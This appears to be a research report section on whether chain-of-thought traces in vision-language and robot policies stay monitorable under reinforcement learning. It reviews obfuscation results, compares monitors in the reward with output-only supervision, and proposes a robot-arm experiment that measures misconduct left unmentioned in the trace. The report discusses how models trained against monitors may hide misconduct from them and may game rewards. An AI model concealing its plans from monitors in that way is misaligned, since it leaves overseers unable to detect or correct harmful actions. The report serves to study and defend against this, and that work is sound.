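Mao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming CoT Obfuscation in VLMs*, trained two vision-language models, Qwen3-VL-8B and Gemma-3-12B, to answer questions about images rather than to control robots. The models earned a reward for correct answers on VIRL, a dataset of visual reasoning problems. On SPA-VL, a dataset of sensitive requests, a language model scored how safe each response was.

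Their measure of monitorability has two stages. First, other models label each trace as good or bad evidence. On VIRL, a good trace must let a text-only model reach the correct answer, and the visual details it cites must be in the image and sufficient. Then GPT-4o tries to recover these labels without seeing the image. The score is

$$\text{G-mean}^2 = \mathrm{TPR}\times\mathrm{TNR}$$

where TPR is the share of good traces GPT-4o labels correctly and TNR is the share of bad ones. A coin flip would score 0.25.

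Under plain GRPO on SPA-VL, the safety reward for the Qwen model rose from 0.617 to 0.852 over 200 steps. Monitorability rose slightly, from 0.648 to 0.685 at about step 80, then fell to 0.394. On VIRL, it fell from 0.544 at step 100 to 0.302 at step 200, close to chance. In a pilot on a third dataset, GQA, monitorability fell from 0.842 to 0.582 while accuracy rose from 45.5% to 62.8%. None of these rewards included a monitor of the trace, so an experiment that adds one needs a control run without it.

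Mao and colleagues call this decline obfuscation, but they use the word more broadly than this report does. They acknowledge that their score can't distinguish a trace that masks its basis from one that is merely shorter. Most traces can also be good even when the score is low. In a sample of 80 traces per dataset from the GRPO-trained Qwen model, 44 on VIRL and 49 on SPA-VL counted as good evidence, but a reader without the image couldn't tell which ones they were.

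They also tried adding a trace monitor's score to the reward, and compared it with their own method, TAME.

| Model and training | Monitorability, SPA-VL | Monitor accuracy, VIRL | Task accuracy, VIRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, GRPO | 0.394 | 57% | 64.6% |
| Qwen, GRPO with trace monitor | 0.463 | 70% | 63.4% |
| Qwen, TAME | 0.561 | 77% | 64.0% |
| Gemma, GRPO | 0.356 | 46% | 55.2% |
| Gemma, GRPO with trace monitor | 0.418 | 68% | 54.7% |
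| Gemma, TAME | 0.512 | 75% | 56.1% |

Putting a monitor in the reward made traces easier to monitor in all four comparisons, which is evidence against the idea that rewarding the trace always backfires. But the score measures how well a reader can judge the evidence in a trace, not whether the model is concealing a bad plan. These tasks did not clearly reward any misconduct that a model would have reason to hide, so the framework would not predict a collapse here.

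TAME leaves the quality of the reasoning trace out of the reward, because Mao and colleagues worry that optimising directly against a monitor could cause obfuscation. Every ten steps, GPT-4o reviews recent attempts and rewrites a prompt that asks for concrete visual details. The model retries its low-scoring attempts with this prompt, then learns to produce the improved responses without the prompt. A second term in the training objective penalises internal activity associated with stock phrases when that activity rises above its level before training.

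Human readers and two monitors not used in training also scored TAME's traces as more monitorable than GRPO's, although the gain varied from 0.10 to 0.42. Part of the advantage may come from stopping earlier. TAME's SPA-VL runs ended near step 100, when the reward levelled off, whereas GRPO ran to step 200. At step 80, GRPO's monitorability with Qwen was 0.685, well above TAME's final 0.561, though GRPO's reward was still rising. Each result also comes from a single run. Saving regular checkpoints and stopping when traces start to deteriorate would be an easy alternative to try first.

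### Keeping the grader away from the trace

According to *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (2025), OpenAI proposed in 2025 to keep traces monitorable by training only against monitors that see the output and not the trace. Much embodied work does the reverse, using rewards that depend on what the model writes. Examples include Pinocchio's reward, NVIDIA's reasoning judge, and the planner rewards at ByteDance and Astribot.

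The two approaches address different problems. OpenAI wants the trace to stay useful for catching misconduct, so it doesn't want the model to have an incentive to make the trace look good. Embodied researchers often start with text that misdescribes the scene or contradicts the movement, and rewarding the text is an obvious way to improve it. A trace that mentions a stopped van that isn't there is a poor safety tool even if nobody has trained against it. But a team that rewards the trace should expect its later monitors to be less trustworthy on whatever the reward covered, and should keep at least one kind of check out of training.

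Hiding the trace from the grader doesn't fully protect the trace either. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* describes two ways in which training on outputs alone can still affect it. A model that learns to produce safe-looking outputs may generalise and write safe-looking reasoning too. And because the output comes after the reasoning, a safe-looking trace can make a safe output more likely, so training favours both. In a robot, the first route could operate wherever one network produces both the text and the movement, though nobody has tested whether learning to move cautiously makes a policy write more cautiously. The second route requires the movement to depend on the text.

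OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* is more reassuring. It reports that reinforcement learning at the scale of OpenAI's frontier models did not appear to reduce monitorability by much, and that models that reasoned for longer were usually easier to monitor. This doesn't directly contradict the decline in Qwen and Gemma, because OpenAI defines monitorability as how well a monitor can predict properties of a model's behaviour, while the vision-language score concerns the quality of the evidence in the trace. The models also differ greatly in size and training.

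OpenAI also found that a smaller model reasoning for longer can match a larger one that reasons briefly, while being easier to monitor. The extra computation is called a "monitorability tax". Longer reasoning would also slow a robot's reactions, and a delay is a much bigger problem for a car than for a chatbot.

### What sensors can check, and what only text can reveal

Robots have an advantage over text models here, because much of what matters about their behaviour is physical. A simulator records speed, position and contact force, and a policy can't change those records by rewriting its trace. In the box example, a distance sensor fixed an incentive that neither judge of the text could. Where engineers can measure a harm directly, it is clearly better to penalise the measured harm than mentions of it in the trace.

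Measurements are also limited because they usually arrive after the movement has begun and don't explain it. Speed records, for example, might not distinguish the planner that slows for zigzag lines from one that slows for pedestrians. A kitchen robot carrying a towel towards a stove isn't doing anything wrong yet, so if its trace mentions drying the towel on the burner, the trace may be the only warning.

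How useful the warning is depends on whether the robot does what it writes. Karnik and colleagues monitored two frozen policies, without using the monitor in any reward, and found that the policies differed greatly in this respect. For the driving model Alpamayo 1.5, steering the text towards correct reasoning raised the number of statements about braking in difficult scenes from 2,701 to 6,066. The total reduction in speed after such statements rose more than proportionally, from 8.4 to 24.0 metres per second. The car also exceeded the expert's speed by less on average, 2.27 instead of 2.57 metres per second.

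For the robot arm, DeepThinkVLA, the gripper moved in the stated direction after only 9.0% of statements about grasping or releasing. It moved the opposite way after 14.9% and didn't noticeably move after the rest. Some of the statements without movement may have come early, while the arm was still approaching the object, but the opposite movements are harder to explain. After statements about releasing, the gripper closed 23.7% of the time and opened 8.7% of the time. Task success was 90% when the whole trace was replaced with gibberish and 86% with the original text, a difference well within chance. This arm's text would give a monitor little information about its next grip, so keeping the monitor out of the reward would protect little.

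Even the driving results are modest overall. Collisions fell from 46 to 32 on the 300 difficult drives, but only from 144 to 136 across all 888 drives, a drop that could be due to chance. Near misses on the difficult drives rose from 15 to 18.

The monitor's mistakes also matter more when it is part of the reward. It caught 86.4% of Alpamayo's incorrect traces and wrongly flagged 10.3% of the correct ones. About a quarter of the traces were incorrect, so roughly 27% of the alarms were false. If only 1% of traces were incorrect, more than nine in ten alarms would be false. An operator can dismiss a false alarm, but false alarms in a reward would repeatedly push the policy away from harmless sentences. Karnik and colleagues warn that even steering a frozen policy too strongly could exploit errors in their monitor.

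### Choosing movements that fit the plan

A method from Wu and colleagues improves agreement between written steps and actions without putting a judge in the reward. The policy samples several action sequences for each written step, and the robot carries out the one whose simulated outcome a vision-language model judges to fit the step best. The method needs no further training once the base policy has learned from demonstrations, which Gemini divided into written steps and the team checked by hand.

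Sampling helps because a policy that often fails may still succeed sometimes. If each sequence achieves the written step with probability $p$, and the $K$ samples are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^K$$

With $p = 0.3$ and five independent samples, the chance that at least one sequence is right is 83%. The robot benefits fully only if the simulator and the judge identify the right sequence.

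The tests used an extended version of the LIBERO simulated tasks, with new instructions, altered scenes and new combinations of skills the policy had already learned. Task success rose by 8% on familiar tasks and by up to 20% under unfamiliar conditions. The method beat earlier approaches by up to 15% on the new skill combinations. Its lead grew with more training data, because a better policy produces better candidates.

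In these tests the robot could try out its movements in parallel copies of the simulated environment, so the predictions were about as good as they could be. A physical robot in a real kitchen would have no such copies, so it would need a learned model of how objects move, and the model's errors would reduce the benefit.

The judge influences the movement and not the text, which is useful for monitoring because the policy gets no reward for writing a harmless-looking plan. The selection also makes the text a better predictor of what the robot will do, so a separate monitor that reads each plan before the robot moves can better anticipate the movement. That monitor would need to be able to stop the robot, because the selection favors movements that match the plan, whether the plan is safe or dangerous. If engineers later retrained the policy on the sequences the judge had picked, the judge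 would also influence training.

### A test on a robot arm

A direct test of obfuscation needs a task in which misconduct increases the reward and a simulator can detect the misconduct. For example, a robot arm has to put a mug on a shelf quickly, and a glass stands in the direct path. The reward depends on success and speed, with no penalty for knocking over the glass, but the simulator records every contact.

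The starting policy should sometimes write that it will push the glass aside, because training can only suppress sentences the policy already writes. Its movements should also depend on its text. Researchers can check this by replacing "push the glass aside" with "go around the glass" and seeing whether the arm changes its route. DeepThinkVLA would be a poor choice unless it passed this check, because the link between its text and its grip is weak.

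The experiment needs three conditions:

- **No monitor:** the policy trains on success and speed alone, and nobody consults a monitor during the project.
- **Monitor for evaluation only:** the reward is the same, but the team uses a monitor's score to decide which checkpoint to keep.
- **Monitor in the reward:** the policy loses points when its trace mentions knocking over or pushing the glass, with separate runs for a small and a large penalty.

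The first two conditions train policies that differ only by chance, so any other difference between them comes from choosing the checkpoint. Using the monitor to make that choice is a mild form of selection, and engineers may do it without thinking of it as training.

Three runs per condition would be too few. Even if all three monitored runs hid the behaviour and none of the others did, a standard exact test would give a p-value of 0.1. With five runs per condition, the same pattern would give 0.008. The team should also save checkpoints regularly, starting with the supervised model.

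At each checkpoint, the simulator gives $b$, the share of attempts in which the arm hits the glass. A second monitor that played no part in training, with people checking a sample, gives $d$, the share of those attempts in which the trace mentions the plan. The most important number is the rate of undisclosed misconduct:

$$u = b(1-d)$$

Suppose the arm at first hits the glass in 40% of attempts and mentions it in 80% of those. The monitor flags 32% of attempts, and $u$, the share with an unmentioned hit, is 8%. After training against the monitor, the arm hits the glass in 30% of attempts but mentions it in only 10% of those. $u$ has risen to 27%, although the monitor now flags only 3% of attempts, which looks like a great success. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a similar safeguard for vision-language models, reporting a "reward-oracle gap" alongside the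 reward.

| Hypothesis | How often the arm hits the glass | How often the trace mentions it when it does | Effect of editing the trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| The monitor improves behaviour | Falls well below the runs without a monitor penalty | Stays about the same | Stays strong |
| The monitor hides behaviour | Stays close to the runs without a monitor penalty | Falls mainly in runs with the penalty | May weaken as the decision stops depending on the text |
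| The text hardly mattered | Stays close to the runs without a monitor penalty | Falls quickly, even with a small penalty | Weak from the start |
| The outcome reward erodes the trace by itself | Rises or stays high in every condition | Falls in every condition | Could go either way |

A mixed result is likely. A small penalty might reduce misconduct while a large one hides it, or the results might differ between seeds. Two extra conditions would make the results more useful to engineers. One would replace the monitor with a consistency critic, which should leave $d$ roughly unchanged if the distinction between mismatch and misconduct holds. The other would penalise contact with the glass directly, to show how much misconduct a simple physical measurement could prevent without anyone judging the text.
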